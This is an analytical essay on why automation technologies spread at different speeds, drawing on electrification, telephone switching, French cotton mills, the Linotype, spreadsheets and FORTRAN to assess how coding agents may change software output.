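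But old buildings cannot explain the whole delay, because American manufacturing was growing too fast. Its capital more than tripled between 1899 and 1919, so even if owners scrapped nothing, at least two thirds of the capital in 1919 was less than 20 years old. Some of the new capital was inventory, and some went into extensions that had to fit existing shafts. With the rest, owners had many chances to build for unit drive, but a good number chose group drive. An engineer at General Electric still recommended group drive for many uses in 1926.

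They had practical reasons. Power from central stations was expensive at first. By David's figures, its real price fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920, to roughly a fifth of its 1902 level. Machine tools were also designed for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their models for unit drive. As late as 1928, a textbook described built-in motors as only a trend.

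Britain's experience also suggests that much of the American delay came from working out the technology. Britain had relied on steam for longer than Japan or the United States, and in the early 1920s its manufacturers used about as much electricity per worker as American ones had in 1907. Yet British manufacturers' productivity growth picked up in the 1920s. David and Wright argue that a country which adopts a technology later can avoid the pioneer's mistakes.

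Reorganising an individual factory probably took little of the 45 years between the first motors and 1929. An owner who put up a new building got the new layout with it, although learning to use the layout well took longer. Owners spent most of the delay waiting for power to become cheap, for suitable machines to become available and for old buildings to wear out. A software company has few buildings to write off, but it too can depend on suppliers whose tools do not yet fit a new way of working.

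## Telephone switching and cotton spinning: reorganising work around a machine

Many factory owners waited for cheap power or for old buildings to wear out, so the time electrification took is only a rough guide to how hard it was to reorganise the work. The difficulty is clearer in two other cases. The American telephone company AT&T was slow partly because it could not automate one task without changing much of the business around it. French cotton spinners were slow because they had to work out by trial and error how to organise a new kind of workplace, and many of their attempts failed.

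### What telephone operators did

Early telephone users told an operator at the local exchange whom they wanted to call, and the operator joined the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard, a task known as call switching. In 1920 operators made up 65% of workers in the American telephone industry and more than half of AT&T's workforce.

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical telephone switch in 1889. In the version that later became common, the caller turns a dial, which sends electrical pulses that move selectors at the exchange until they complete the circuit. AT&T installed its first dial telephones only in 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. By 1930, 32% of its telephones had dials, and by 1940, 60%. A machine replaced the last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978, nearly 90 years after Strowger's invention. Feigenbaum and Gross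 (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company archives, newspapers and census records to find out why the change took so long.

Most calls in a large city passed through two operators. The "A" operator took the caller's request and passed it to a "B" operator, who rang the other telephone and completed the connection. At busy times an "A" operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour. She also timed the calls and wrote the tickets the company used for billing. Other operators looked up numbers, set up long-distance calls or helped callers who had given a wrong number or had a faulty line. When AT&T removed the "A" operator, it had to find another way to do all the work she had handled.

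| Part of the business | With operators | With dial telephones |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Callers gave the name of an exchange and four digits | Callers dialled the exchange as a three-character prefix |
| Equipment | Telephones had no dial | Every subscriber needed a new telephone and directory |
| Billing | The "A" operator timed calls and wrote tickets | Other workers took over these duties |
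| Help and emergencies | The operator who answered could assist | Callers needed a separate way to reach help |
| Customers' habits | Callers spoke to a person | Callers learned to dial from demonstrations, newspapers and film previews |
| Costs | Wages rose with the number of calls | Equipment cost much the same however many people called |

Telephone numbers changed because a dial has only ten positions and cannot take the name of an exchange. AT&T assigned letters to the digits so that callers could dial the start of the name. Feigenbaum and Gross count this among the most important changes and suggest that dial service might not have been possible without it. The change in costs involved regulators, because AT&T needed their approval to alter its prices.

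### When a cheaper machine raises costs

Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to explain how such connections can slow a machine's adoption. In the model, a company carries out several activities, such as billing and directory services. Each activity has its own task and also relies on one shared task, here call switching. People or machines can do each task.

The cost of an activity starts at 1. It falls by α/2 for each of its two tasks that a machine does. It also falls by β if both tasks use the same method, whether that is people or machines, so β is the value of a good fit. This gives three possible costs:

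- People do everything: 1 − β
- A machine does only the shared task: 1 − α/2
- Machines do everything: 1 − α − β

Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. The cost is 0.85 when people do everything. If the company mechanises only the switching, the cost rises to 0.90, even though the machine switches more cheaply than an operator. If it mechanises everything, the cost falls to 0.65, but with ten activities it has to pay for eleven conversions instead of one. In general, mechanising only the shared task cannot save money unless α/2 is greater than β. A company can therefore have good reason to keep its operators until the machine improves or the market grows enough to justify the full conversion.

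The model assumes the value of a good fit, so it is not evidence that fit mattered at AT&T. For evidence, Feigenbaum and Gross compared who worked for the telephone companies before and after the change, using the censuses from 1910 to 1940 for about 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people. Of these cities, 261 changed over to dial, most of them in a single step. The number of operators there fell by about 36% compared with other cities. (Feigenbaum and Gross write "nearly 50%", but that treats a difference in logarithms as a percentage.) The remaining operators were older on average, probably because the calls that still needed a person were harder. Telephone companies employed fewer electricians but roughly 7 to 14% more clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers.

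The census figures show changes in many jobs besides the one the machine took over, which is good evidence that AT&T rearranged its exchanges when it mechanised them. The figures do not show how many years of the delay came from having to rearrange them.

### A well-informed company that waited

The usual reasons for adopting a technology late do not apply to AT&T. It could raise capital easily and was large enough to spread the cost of development. It owned its equipment manufacturer, Western Electric, so it could have switches built to its needs without negotiating with an outside supplier. It also knew the technology well. In 1904 it observed exchanges in five cities run by smaller independent companies that had begun to use Strowger's switch, and it later bought some of these companies. From 1907 its engineers tested automatic switching almost continuously.

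The machine was not ready either. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s brought no real savings and no better service than operators gave, and the machines took about another decade to match operators' speed and accuracy. These technical limits are the most obvious rival explanation for the first 30 years. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute some of the technical work to interdependence, because engineers had to make the new exchanges work with those that still had operators. That is fair for equipment such as the semi-mechanical switchboards that linked the two. But a switch that connects calls slowly or wrongly would be a bad purchase for any company, however it organised its work. Both causes contributed before 1919, and the records are not enough to fully separate their effects.

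In 1917 AT&T began recommending mechanical switching to its regional companies, but only for large cities. Its engineers expected the machines to reduce the need for operators by 70 to 80%. Large cities came first because the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of subscribers. There are about half a million possible pairs among 1,000 subscribers and more than a billion among 45,000. In a big city, operators had more exchange names to learn and more switchboard positions to reach, and more operators handled each call.

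Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual switching rises in proportion to the number of possible pairs of subscribers. The saving from a machine then grows with the square of the number of subscribers, so a city with ten times as many would save about a hundred times as much. The order in which cities changed over fits this well. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in their data had at least some dial service, as did 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest.

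The square rule probably exaggerates how fast costs rose. Census figures that Feigenbaum and Gross reproduce show that Americans made more than twice as many calls in 1922 as in 1907. Operators still connected most of them, yet the industry employed about 12.7 people per million calls in both years. Better switchboards may have offset the growing complexity, and the largest cities may have done worse than the national average. Still, manual switching handled growth better overall than the rule implies, which helps explain why AT&T could wait.

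Conversion took 60 years after 1919 mostly because small exchanges needed only a few operators, so a machine saved them little. In 1940, 43.5% of Americans still lived in rural areas. The Depression and wartime limits on copper also slowed the work for some years. By then AT&T had a standard procedure: it installed the equipment, handed out telephones and directories, taught people to dial, hired temporary operators for the transition and finally connected the wires. Interdependence made the early conversions hard to work out, but later adoption was slow, with the last town waiting until 1978, because the savings were small.

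Some independent companies used Strowger's switch in small rural exchanges long before AT&T did, because they found it hard to staff a switchboard day and night. A small exchange probably also had fewer links to the rest of the company's work, so there was less to change.

### Was monopoly to blame?

AT&T had little competition in most of its markets, and regulators limited its profits, so it may have seen no reason to cut costs. This is the main alternative explanation for the whole 90 years. Feigenbaum and Gross answer that the rules rewarded investment in machines. Regulators set telephone rates to allow a certain return on capital, so a company that bought expensive equipment could ask for higher rates. Newspapers at the time reported rate increases that companies justified by the cost of the dial system. AT&T also wanted to grow, and the switchboard limited its growth.

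Feigenbaum and Gross note that mechanisation was slow in other countries too. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. In Australia the dates were 1912 and 1991. American regulation is therefore unlikely to explain the delay. But state-owned postal organisations ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison does not rule out a lack of competition as a cause. Feigenbaum and Gross concede that this is hard to settle. They suspect that competition would have slowed mechanisation by dividing the market into smaller networks, and cite a study of cement plants, which were less likely to buy efficient kilns when they had more competitors.

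The harder problem in replacing operators was that call switching shaped the work of people who had never sat at a switchboard, from directory printers to accountants. Operators, like many workers, also combined several tasks, which may have made them harder to replace, since a machine that connects calls does not write billing tickets. But this was not in itself a lasting obstacle, because AT&T was able to give the remaining duties to other employees when it mechanised.

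Public opposition may have added to the delay. Newspapers reported the job losses in town after town, and Congress held hearings. The worry was justified for women already working as operators. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) found that these women were more likely to have lower-paid occupations or no job ten years later. But later generations of young women were as likely to work as before, because clerical and service jobs grew.

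### Cotton mills without a model

AT&T could work out a procedure once and repeat it in hundreds of towns. The French cotton industry had hundreds of separate owners, and each had to find a good arrangement or copy one from a neighbour.

Before mechanisation, women spun cotton at home on a wheel, one thread at a time. Merchants brought them the raw cotton and collected the yarn. In the 1760s and 1770s British inventors built three machines that spun many threads at once: the spinning jenny, the water-frame and the mule. By one estimate, the earliest jennies tripled what a worker could produce. The machines usually ran on water power and were too expensive and complicated to leave unsupervised in people's homes, so spinning moved into mills.

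Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, studied this move in France, where mills spread quickly from about 1800. Owners could buy machines from several French makers but had no proven design for the mill. Like the owners of electrified factories a century later, they had to decide where to put the machines and how to bring power to them. A mill had to be wide enough for one worker to tend two spinning mules standing back to back, and its walls had to withstand constant vibration. Large windows mattered because gas lamps could set fire to cotton dust.

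Mill owners also had to work out how to pay their workers. Merchants had paid home spinners by the piece, but in a mill the pace of the whole line determined how much yarn came out, so an owner could not tell what each worker had contributed. Some owners paid teams and let the members divide the money. Others hired whole families and paid each family by the piece. British mills settled on a solution only around 1830, when they began to pay more than the going wage to encourage effort.

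Few founders of early French mills had relevant experience. In a sample of owners of 148 of these mills, 62.5% were traders, bankers or commercial employees. They could learn something from Britain, but British owners were still experimenting, British law restricted the export of machines and knowledge, and the first British manuals on good practice didn't appear until the 1830s. French mills also relied more on water power and had more space in the countryside, so a design that worked in Manchester could be wrong for them.

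### How the weakest mills disappeared

Juhász and colleagues compared 340 mills from a government survey of 1806 with 528 from a manufacturing census of about 1840, using each mill's value of output per worker, adjusted for price changes. Hand spinners worked at home, so every mill in the 1806 survey used the new machines. Differences between those mills therefore cannot be due to some owners having mechanised and others not. The figures on electric motors, by contrast, combine reorganised factories with old ones.

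In 1806, a mill at the 90th percentile of productivity produced 8.7 times as much per worker as a mill at the 10th percentile. By 1840 the ratio had fallen to 3.2. Average output per worker more than doubled over the same period (Juhász and colleagues report a rise of 82 log points). All of this growth came after the mills had mechanised.

Productivity grew fastest at the weaker end of the industry, by 3.9% a year at the 10th percentile compared with 1.0% at the 90th. The table shows these rates, and those for two other industries, as multiples.

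| Industry | Period | 10th percentile | Middle plant | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spinning | 1806–1840 | 3.8 times | 2.1 times | 1.4 times |
| Metallurgy | 1811–1840 | 1.9 times | 1.8 times | 2.4 times |
| Paper milling | 1794–1840 | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |

Juhász and colleagues write that the disappearance of the worst mills "largely" drove productivity growth in cotton spinning, but they don't give a percentage. In *Technology adoption and productivity growth*, their VoxEU summary for a wider audience, they wrote "almost entirely". A rough calculation supports the more cautious "largely". If general progress would have raised every mill's productivity by 1.0% a year, the rate seen at the 90th percentile, it accounts for about 40% of the average growth of 2.4% a year. The remaining 60% or so came from the worse mills catching up with the best or disappearing.

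The gap narrowed mainly because bad mills closed and better ones opened. Only about 17 of the 340 mills of 1806 (5%) were still there in 1840. Juhász and colleagues matched mills by the owner's name or, where a place had only one, by location, so they will have missed some survivors. But the same method found survival rates of 37.7% in metallurgy and 11.8% in paper milling, although the paper-milling figure covers 12 more years. In places that had a single cotton mill in 1806, only 13% of the mills survived under any owner. This suggests that many of the buildings themselves were unsuitable, since replacing bad managers would have cost a new owner less than rebuilding.

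A second model, from Juhász and colleagues, explains why the early mills differed so much. A mill owner has to get several things right, such as the layout, the power supply and the management of workers, and a serious mistake in any of them greatly reduces output. If each of three mistakes halves output, a mill with all three produces an eighth as much as a mill with none. Early owners had little information to guide them, so some made several mistakes, while later owners could copy a mill that worked. In this model, the weakest mills disappear and the productivity of the best stays the same, which is close to what happened in cotton.

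### Iron and paper as a comparison

Between 1806 and 1840, France went through wars, transport improved and inventors kept working, and any of these could have closed weak mills. Metallurgy and paper milling help to separate such causes from the effects of reorganisation. Both industries went through the same decades and adopted new technology from Britain, but they had already worked in plants for centuries. Paper makers adopted a machine that formed the sheets, and they often rebuilt only the part of the plant where it stood. Iron makers changed from charcoal to coal by modifying or replacing furnaces within existing works.

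The table shows that plants across the whole range became more productive in both industries, and in metallurgy the best plants improved most. If war or better roads had been enough to remove the weakest producers, these industries should have lost theirs too. Something particular to cotton must have removed its weakest producers, and the most obvious candidate is the need to set up an unfamiliar kind of workplace.

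The comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, because cotton also differed in other ways. Its mills were larger, and half of them were no more than about three years old in 1806. Juhász and colleagues checked many such differences. The pattern remained when they left out mills with fewer than ten workers, some of which may have been little more than workshops. It also appeared in both northern and southern France, although Napoleon's blockade of British goods had protected the two regions to different degrees. The researchers call the evidence suggestive and reorganisation the "most promising candidate", and a comparison of three industries can hardly support a stronger claim.

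More direct evidence comes from 58 mills whose construction dates and dimensions historians know. Mills built before 1820 had up to seven storeys, and their floor plans ranged from squares to buildings ten times as long as they were wide. Later mills mostly had about three storeys and were about twice as long as wide. Mills close to that shape were also more likely to survive until 1840. The sample is small and probably contains too many large, successful mills, but leaving out failures would tend to understate how much experimentation took place.

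### Better machines or better mills

The main alternative explanation is that the machines improved. *After the great inventions* (Maw, 2021) cites estimates that the cost of turning raw cotton into yarn in Britain kept falling long after the original inventions, with sharp declines up to the early 1800s and again in the 1820s. If French owners' machines varied widely in quality in 1806, and all the owners had good ones by 1840, productivity would have converged without anyone learning to lay out a mill.

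Juhász and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. Equipment also kept improving in metallurgy and paper milling, where the weakest plants did not disappear in the same way. The pattern in cotton remained when they excluded every mill that used the spinning jenny, the oldest of the three machines. Better machines should also have helped the best mills, but those mills improved by only 40% in 34 years.

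In 1806, mills that had opened within about the last three years produced roughly 75% more per worker than older ones, and the gap was almost as large between mills with the same types of machine. This suggests that owners were not mainly learning to run the machines, because older mills, whose workers had more practice, would then have been ahead. Owners of newer mills could study the mistakes of earlier ones before they built. By 1840, when good designs were widely known, newer mills no longer had an advantage. The survey records only the type of machine, not its quality, so newer mills may have had better versions of the same type. Improved machines probably explain part of the growth, but they do not explain the changing shapes of the buildings.

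Good practice seems to have spread over short distances. In 1806, cotton mills closer to one of the best mills were more productive, even within the same administrative district. This link was much weaker in the other two industries, and in cotton it had almost vanished by 1840. The link may partly reflect good locations, although it held when Juhász and colleagues took account of fast streams and nearby coal. Hiring was one way good practice could spread. According to historical accounts, English engineers built a mill in Toulouse, and other local owners then hired some of them.

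Copying was not enough to save most of the early French mills, however. The industry learned faster than its individual firms did. An owner who had paid for a bad building might know what was wrong with it but be unable to afford another. Japan's cotton industry followed a similar pattern later in the century. Braguinsky and Hounshell, in *Spinning Tales about Japanese Cotton Spinning*, argue that historians have overstated how easily the best technology spread there by imitation, and that competition and the transfer of assets between firms also played an important part.

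Trial and error can also delay adoption. If those who build later do better, a careful owner has a reason to let others build first. Juhász and colleagues suggest this as one reason major technologies spread slowly. However, their data cover only people who built a mill, so they cannot show how many held back.

### Recognising the two causes in other industries

Interdependence often occurs alongside trial and error. AT&T learned a good deal from failed trials, and a cotton mill's layout affected its power supply and staffing. But the two factors leave different evidence, so researchers can look for each in any industry that adopts a new machine.

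| What to look at | If interdependence causes the delay | If trial and error causes the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that change only one step | They gain little or even lose, while firms that change the connected steps together gain much more | Their results vary, and so do those of firms that change everything |
| Firms with the same machine | Those with fewer connected steps benefit sooner | They differ widely at first, and the gap narrows as good methods spread |
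| Ways of arranging the work | Jobs, equipment and rules change at about the same time | Many arrangements exist at first, and most firms later settle on a few |
| Early and late adopters | Late adopters have an advantage only if suppliers or partners have changed in the meantime | Late adopters do better because they can copy what worked |

Each of these signs can mislead if taken alone. Firms with the same machine may differ because they serve different customers, and late adopters may have bought a better model. A comparison such as the one with iron and paper helps because it shows how much firms differ, and how fast they converge, when they adopt new equipment without having to reorganise. It also helps to check whether the machine would have saved money. If a mechanical exchange would have cost a small town more than it saved, keeping operators until the 1970s was not a sign of an organisational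 problem.

The two causes of delay also have different remedies. A firm held back by interdependence may already know what to change, but it needs the authority to change everything at once. AT&T had that authority over its own exchanges, though not over its customers or regulators. If firms are held back by the need for trial and error, authority helps little until somebody finds an arrangement that works, and progress depends on how many firms experiment and how easily others can see the results. To tell which cause is delaying firms, researchers need to know how each firm organised its work as well as which machine it bought. A count of companies that use coding agents doesn't show how those companies organised their work.

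## Craft automation that spread quickly, and earlier attempts to industrialise software

Electric motors, dial telephones and cotton mills may be misleading guides to how long automation takes, because historians study them partly for their slowness. Historians have much less to explain when a machine replaces a skilled worker without trouble.

In *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, Barnett (1926) studied machines that took over skilled trades in the United States and found that several spread quickly. By his count, the Linotype typesetting machine came into general use within ten years. A stone-planing machine took about seven years, one kind of bottle-making machine about six, and a later automatic kind five. He found that manufacturers' reluctance did little to slow adoption. Machines spread slowly when they still needed improvement, could not yet make the full range of goods, or belonged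 to a patent holder who licensed only a few firms. Barnett did not list the need to reorganise the plant among the causes of delay.

Barnett's choice of cases is also biased, because he wanted to know what happens to workers when a machine takes over their trade and so looked only at machines that had succeeded. His dates make adoption look fast, too. A practical stone-planer existed from about 1880, but few firms used one until about 1895, and in another chapter Barnett treats its introduction as complete only by 1915. Its introduction took either seven years or 35, depending on the start and end dates used.

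### The Linotype

In the 1880s compositors still set type much as printers had in the sixteenth century. They picked metal letters out of a case one at a time, arranged them in lines, and sorted every letter back into the case after printing. Inventors had tried to mechanise this work since the 1820s. Some of their machines set type three times as fast as a very good compositor, according to History of Information's *Why Linotype Succeeded*, but somebody still had to sort the letters. The machines saved money only if the owner gave the sorting to women or boys on low wages, which the London compositors' union refused to accept. Employers did try such machines, and *Type Composing Machines*, a printer's account, mentions a firm with the remains of nearly twenty in its vaults.

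The Linotype, which a New York daily first used in 1886, removed the need to sort used type by hand. The operator typed the text on a keyboard, and the machine lined up small moulds and cast a whole line of type from molten metal. It then returned the moulds to their places, and printers could melt down the used lines. The operator worked from the same copy as a hand compositor and produced columns of type for the same pages, so editors, proofreaders and press crews could work as before.

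The New-York Tribune had 42 Linotypes by 1889 (Library of Congress, 2022), almost a quarter of the 178 built by then. According to Barnett's figures, the manufacturer built fewer than 70 a year until 1891, then 288 in 1892 and 1,076 in 1895. In January 1904 about 7,500 were in use in the United States and Canada. Barnett estimated that they could do the work of 36,000 hand compositors.

Nearly everything a compositor knew remained useful at the Linotype keyboard. Employers in several cities tried unskilled operators and gave up. The printers' union accepted the machine but insisted that printers run it, and some local branches bought or rented machines for members to practise on. Even so, 15 New York offices that installed Linotypes cut the number of printers they employed from 1,512 to 968.

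Publishers could install the Linotype first and change the work around it later. They moved operators from piece rates to weekly pay and, in most places, from a ten-hour day to eight hours. They also enlarged their newspapers, and editors became more willing to discard text already set in type.

Kjaer (1929), in *Productivity of Labor in Newspaper Printing*, a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, measured the hours of work needed for four newspaper pages. In 1896 hand compositors took 350 hours to set the type, and machine operators took 57. A composing room without machines needed 385 hours in all, so switching to machine typesetting and changing nothing else would have cut the total to 92. But a representative room with machines needed 204 hours in 1916. Compositors still set part of the type by hand, and publishers put on extra staff to get the paper out sooner.

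By 1926 the same room needed only 145 hours. Machine typesetting had become only slightly faster, taking 71 hours in a typical room in 1916 and 64 in 1926. Most of the saving in that decade therefore probably came from other composing-room work, 30 to 40 years after the first Linotypes. These figures come from a handful of newspapers, but they suggest that later reorganisation can bring large gains even when a machine fits easily into existing work.

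### The spreadsheet

Accountants used to work out budgets on ledger sheets, large paper grids on which changing one figure could mean recalculating everything. VisiCalc, released for the Apple computer in October 1979, kept the grid and recalculated it automatically. The magazine article *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge* (Levy, 1984) describes an accountant in Cincinnati who cut a 20-hour task to 15 minutes with a spreadsheet.

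Sales rose quickly. VisiCalc sold about 7,600 copies in its first six months, based on the monthly figures in *VisiCalc 1979*. Levy expected Americans to buy more than a million spreadsheet programs in 1984. Lotus 1-2-3, a rival that overtook VisiCalc, had sales of $53 million in its first year and $156 million in its second, according to The Wall Street Journal (2019). Sales do not show what share of accountants used the programs, but the spreadsheet almost certainly spread within about five years.

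The input was still a set of figures and the output was still a completed sheet, so clients did not have to change anything. Levy tells of an accountant who finished a rush job in an hour or two but waited two days to send it, and the client praised him for working overtime.

Work was reorganised within five years. The chief financial officer of the insurer Connecticut Mutual could not get the information he wanted from his experts, so he took an Apple home for the weekend and produced it himself. The experts learned VisiCalc the following week. Elsewhere, junior analysts wrote long reports without help from secretaries or the data-processing department, and managers who had received figures every quarter began to get them weekly or daily. Spreadsheets were not always checked adequately. A Texas oil and gas company lost millions of dollars on an acquisition because of errors in a spreadsheet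 and fired several executives. Levy interviewed mainly enthusiasts, so his examples show what changes were possible by 1984 rather than how common they were.

### The FORTRAN compiler

FORTRAN is the closest of these cases to coding agents because it automated part of programming itself. In the early 1950s almost all programmers wrote in the machine's own instructions or a close shorthand for them. In April 1957 IBM sent users of its 704 computer the first FORTRAN compiler, which translated programs written in an easier language into those instructions. Users could then write a formula much as it appears in a textbook.

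Backus, who led the FORTRAN project, recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that earlier systems for "automatic programming" made computers run five to ten times slower, and that promoters had oversold them. Many programmers concluded that nobody could automate the writing of efficient programs. Backus's team therefore cared less about the language than about the speed of the finished program. They believed few people would accept FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones.

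In September 1957, Backus reported on 35 sites in a memo, *Present Status of FORTRAN*. Twelve could not use FORTRAN or had problems it was not meant for. About a third of the other 23 already used it for at least half of their programs. In April 1958, more than half of 26 sites used it for over half of their problems. That autumn, Backus reported in *Automatic Programming* (1958) that FORTRAN produced more than half of the machine instructions for some 60 sites.

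The often-repeated claim that half of all 704 programming had moved to FORTRAN within 18 months is plausible but less certain than it sounds. The 1958 paper does not explain how Backus chose the 26 sites, and its summary says only that FORTRAN was "thought" to produce half of the instructions. According to the 1957 memo, sites most often avoided using FORTRAN for a few very large programs that took up most of the machine's running time. So even if half of new programs were written in FORTRAN, they could have accounted for much less than half of the computers' running time.

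With FORTRAN, the output was still a deck of punched cards with instructions for the same computer. The input changed a little, because somebody had to write the problem as FORTRAN statements. Learning to do this took little time. *Fortran Automatic Coding System* (Backus et al., 1957) describes a programmer who attended a one-day course, studied the manual and then wrote 47 statements in four hours, which the compiler turned into about 1,000 instructions.

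Programming jobs also changed. In larger organisations, a programmer used to decide how a program should work and a coder wrote out the instructions. Cooper, a software engineer, argues in *These are the days of miracle and wonder* that languages such as FORTRAN let one person do both, because the compiler took over much of the coder's work.

IBM's Service Bureau Corporation found that each tested instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN. Backus estimated that programming and testing made up half to three quarters of the total cost of solving a problem. Cutting that part to a quarter of its previous level would lower the total by 38 to 56%, so the same budget would solve 1.6 to 2.3 times as many problems.

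### From standard parts to software factories

FORTRAN made programmers faster, but they still had to build most programs from scratch. At a 1968 NATO conference on software engineering, Doug McIlroy of Bell Telephone Laboratories proposed to change that. His laboratory had about 100 general-purpose computers from a dozen manufacturers and had to write much the same software for each (The Register, 2008). McIlroy's *Mass Produced Software Components* (1969) described his proposal as "simply industrialism" in programming terms. It called for families of standard routines that differed in precision, robustness, generality and speed, so that a programmer who needed square roots could choose a fast, rough version or a slower, exact one from a catalogue.

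Under this plan, programmers would spend less time writing code and more time choosing parts and fitting them together. But no one could order from a catalogue until suppliers had made the parts, and suppliers had little reason to make them without buyers. McIlroy's later work on the Unix operating system put some of the idea into practice. The trade journal Dr Dobb's declared in 2013 that programmers had finally emerged from 40 years of "incompatibility and limited reuse", according to *Have Software Components finally arrived* (2015). Programmers now routinely build on code that others have written, so the idea succeeded, but it took decades.

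In *Software Components*, Lampson suggests that complaints about slow software development continued despite such progress because computers became about 100 times more powerful every decade and people kept attempting programs at the limit of what they could write.

Other companies tried to organise software development like factory production. System Development Corporation, a Californian firm that had programmed air-defence systems, opened a "software factory" in the mid-1970s. Project teams worked out what each customer needed, and a central group built and tested the programs with standard tools and procedures. But project managers often preferred to keep their own programmers, and the company gave up the factory after a few years.

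Japanese manufacturers persisted longer. Hitachi opened a software factory in 1969, and Toshiba, NEC and Fujitsu followed. They trained staff in common methods, tracked defects closely and reused code from earlier systems. The management scholar Michael Cusumano, who studied these factories, found substantial gains in productivity and reliability. But the approach worked best where successive customers wanted similar systems, such as control software for power stations. The factories made part of the work routine, which is harder when each program is new.

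With the design-automation tools of the 1980s, known as computer-aided software engineering, developers drew diagrams of the data and processing steps. The tools checked the diagrams for contradictions and often generated some of the code. Unlike a compiler, they were useful only after everyone on the team had adopted the design method they required. Many firms bought the tools but used them little.

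### Why Brooks expected no silver bullet

In 1986 Fred Brooks, who had managed a large IBM operating system project, argued in his essay "No Silver Bullet" that no single development would make software production ten times more productive, reliable or simple within a decade. *Let's talk about LLMs*, a 2026 essay by a working programmer, applies his argument to AI.

Brooks divided the difficulties of software into two kinds. Essential difficulty lies in working out what the program must do, how its parts fit together and whether that design is right. Accidental difficulty comes from the tools, as when programmers had to write machine instructions by hand. He argued that the essential difficulties are the hard ones, and that languages such as FORTRAN had already removed the largest accidental ones.

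If a tool removes a share *s* of all effort, productivity rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Removing half of the effort doubles productivity, and a tenfold gain requires removing nine tenths. Brooks thought that accidental difficulty made up less than nine tenths of the remaining effort, so removing all of it could not give a tenfold gain. He also saw no single tool that would remove enough of the essential difficulty. "Automatic programming" meant generating a program from a statement of the problem. Brooks quoted the computer scientist David Parnas, who considered the term a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language.

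Coding agents cast doubt on the assumption that such tools remove only accidental difficulty. To fix a bug from a user's complaint, an agent has to find the cause and design a change, and many agents also write tests. Brooks counted design and testing among the essential tasks. *Let's talk about LLMs* therefore underestimates agents by basing its argument mainly on the limited value of producing code faster.

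Cooper is more doubtful. He argues that agents can write code and do research but cannot take over design, because they lack the programmers' understanding of the whole program. In his own example, an agent proposed a design for a tool to check a software library's configuration. The first design missed much of how the library worked, but it improved after each of two explanations from Cooper. The agent needed an expert, but it did a good part of the design work.

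*Let's talk about LLMs* also asks why anyone should believe that the latest models are revolutionary when people wrongly said the same about earlier ones. Programmers in 1954 doubted automatic programming for similar reasons. Their doubts were justified for the systems they had used, but not for FORTRAN, which came out three years later. Past exaggeration is a reason to test a new tool, but it doesn't show what the tool can do.

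Agents would still have to remove nine tenths of all effort to produce a tenfold gain, and that effort includes the time people spend deciding what to build and checking the result. Finding out what customers want also remains difficult. The programmer pragdave argued in early 2025 that people cannot state their needs accurately in advance, so an AI system that works from their description will build the wrong thing. Agents can help by producing a trial version within hours for customers to react to, but customers still have to try it and decide what they want.

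### What separates the quick cases from the slow ones

Some of the contrast between quick and slow cases comes from the choice of starting date. The Linotype looks quick if the count begins in 1886, but by then inventors had been building typesetting machines for more than 60 years. The count for electric motors usually begins in 1883, when most motors were too weak for heavy machinery. AT&T would look faster if the count began with its first dial telephones in 1919, because 60% of its telephones had dials 21 years later. It would still be slower than the Linotype, the spreadsheet or FORTRAN.

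The table compares these three quick cases with three slow ones: separate motors for each factory machine, dial telephones and French cotton mills.

| Condition | Quick cases that meet it | Slow cases that lack it | Slow cases that do not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine takes the same input and gives the same output | 3 of 3, though FORTRAN's input changed slightly | 2 of 3 | Spinning machines also turned raw cotton into yarn |
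| It fits into the existing workplace | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | None |
| It replaces a step that makes up much of the cost | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Operators were a large cost for AT&T, and the share for cotton is unclear |
| One buyer can adopt it alone | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Factory and mill owners could also decide alone |

Fit with the existing workplace is the only condition that separates all six cases. A good fit seems to make adoption quick, but the size of the early gain depends on how much of the total work the machine replaces. A motor that turned the old line shafts fitted well into a factory but raised output little, because power was a small part of the cost. Typesetting, by contrast, took about 90% of the hours in a composing room without machines.

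Six cases cannot establish this as a rule, especially since three of them were chosen because they spread quickly. A machine can also spread quickly without preserving the skill of the workers it replaces. Among Barnett's other machines, the automatic bottle devices spread within five years, although their attendants needed little of the glass blowers' skill.

Coding agents meet most of these conditions. An agent takes an issue and delivers a pull request, and a single developer can start using one. But coding may be a much smaller part of software development than typesetting was of composing-room work. Brooks's rule of thumb for planning a software project gave coding one sixth of the time. If that is still roughly right, an agent that made coding instant and changed nothing else would raise output by only 20%.

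## Why faster coding yields a smaller rise in finished software

Brooks's rule of thumb is decades older than coding agents, so the 20% it implies is only a rough guess. Demirer and colleagues studied developers who adopted AI tools and found that, across three generations of tools, commits rose by a total of 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%. They explain the difference with a model in which each stage of the work limits how much is gained by speeding up the stage before it. If the model is roughly right, a company that already has fast coding agents gains little from faster ones and much more from changing the work that comes after coding.

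### Counting output at six layers

The study divides software production into six layers: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each layer needs the output of the layer below plus more human effort, such as deciding which changes belong together, reviewing them or preparing the release.

Demirer and colleagues studied a sample of more than 100,000 developers. They combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used GitHub's AI tools, and identified users of other tools by traces in public code. For example, Claude Code reads an instruction file with a fixed name, so a developer who has edited such a file probably uses the tool.

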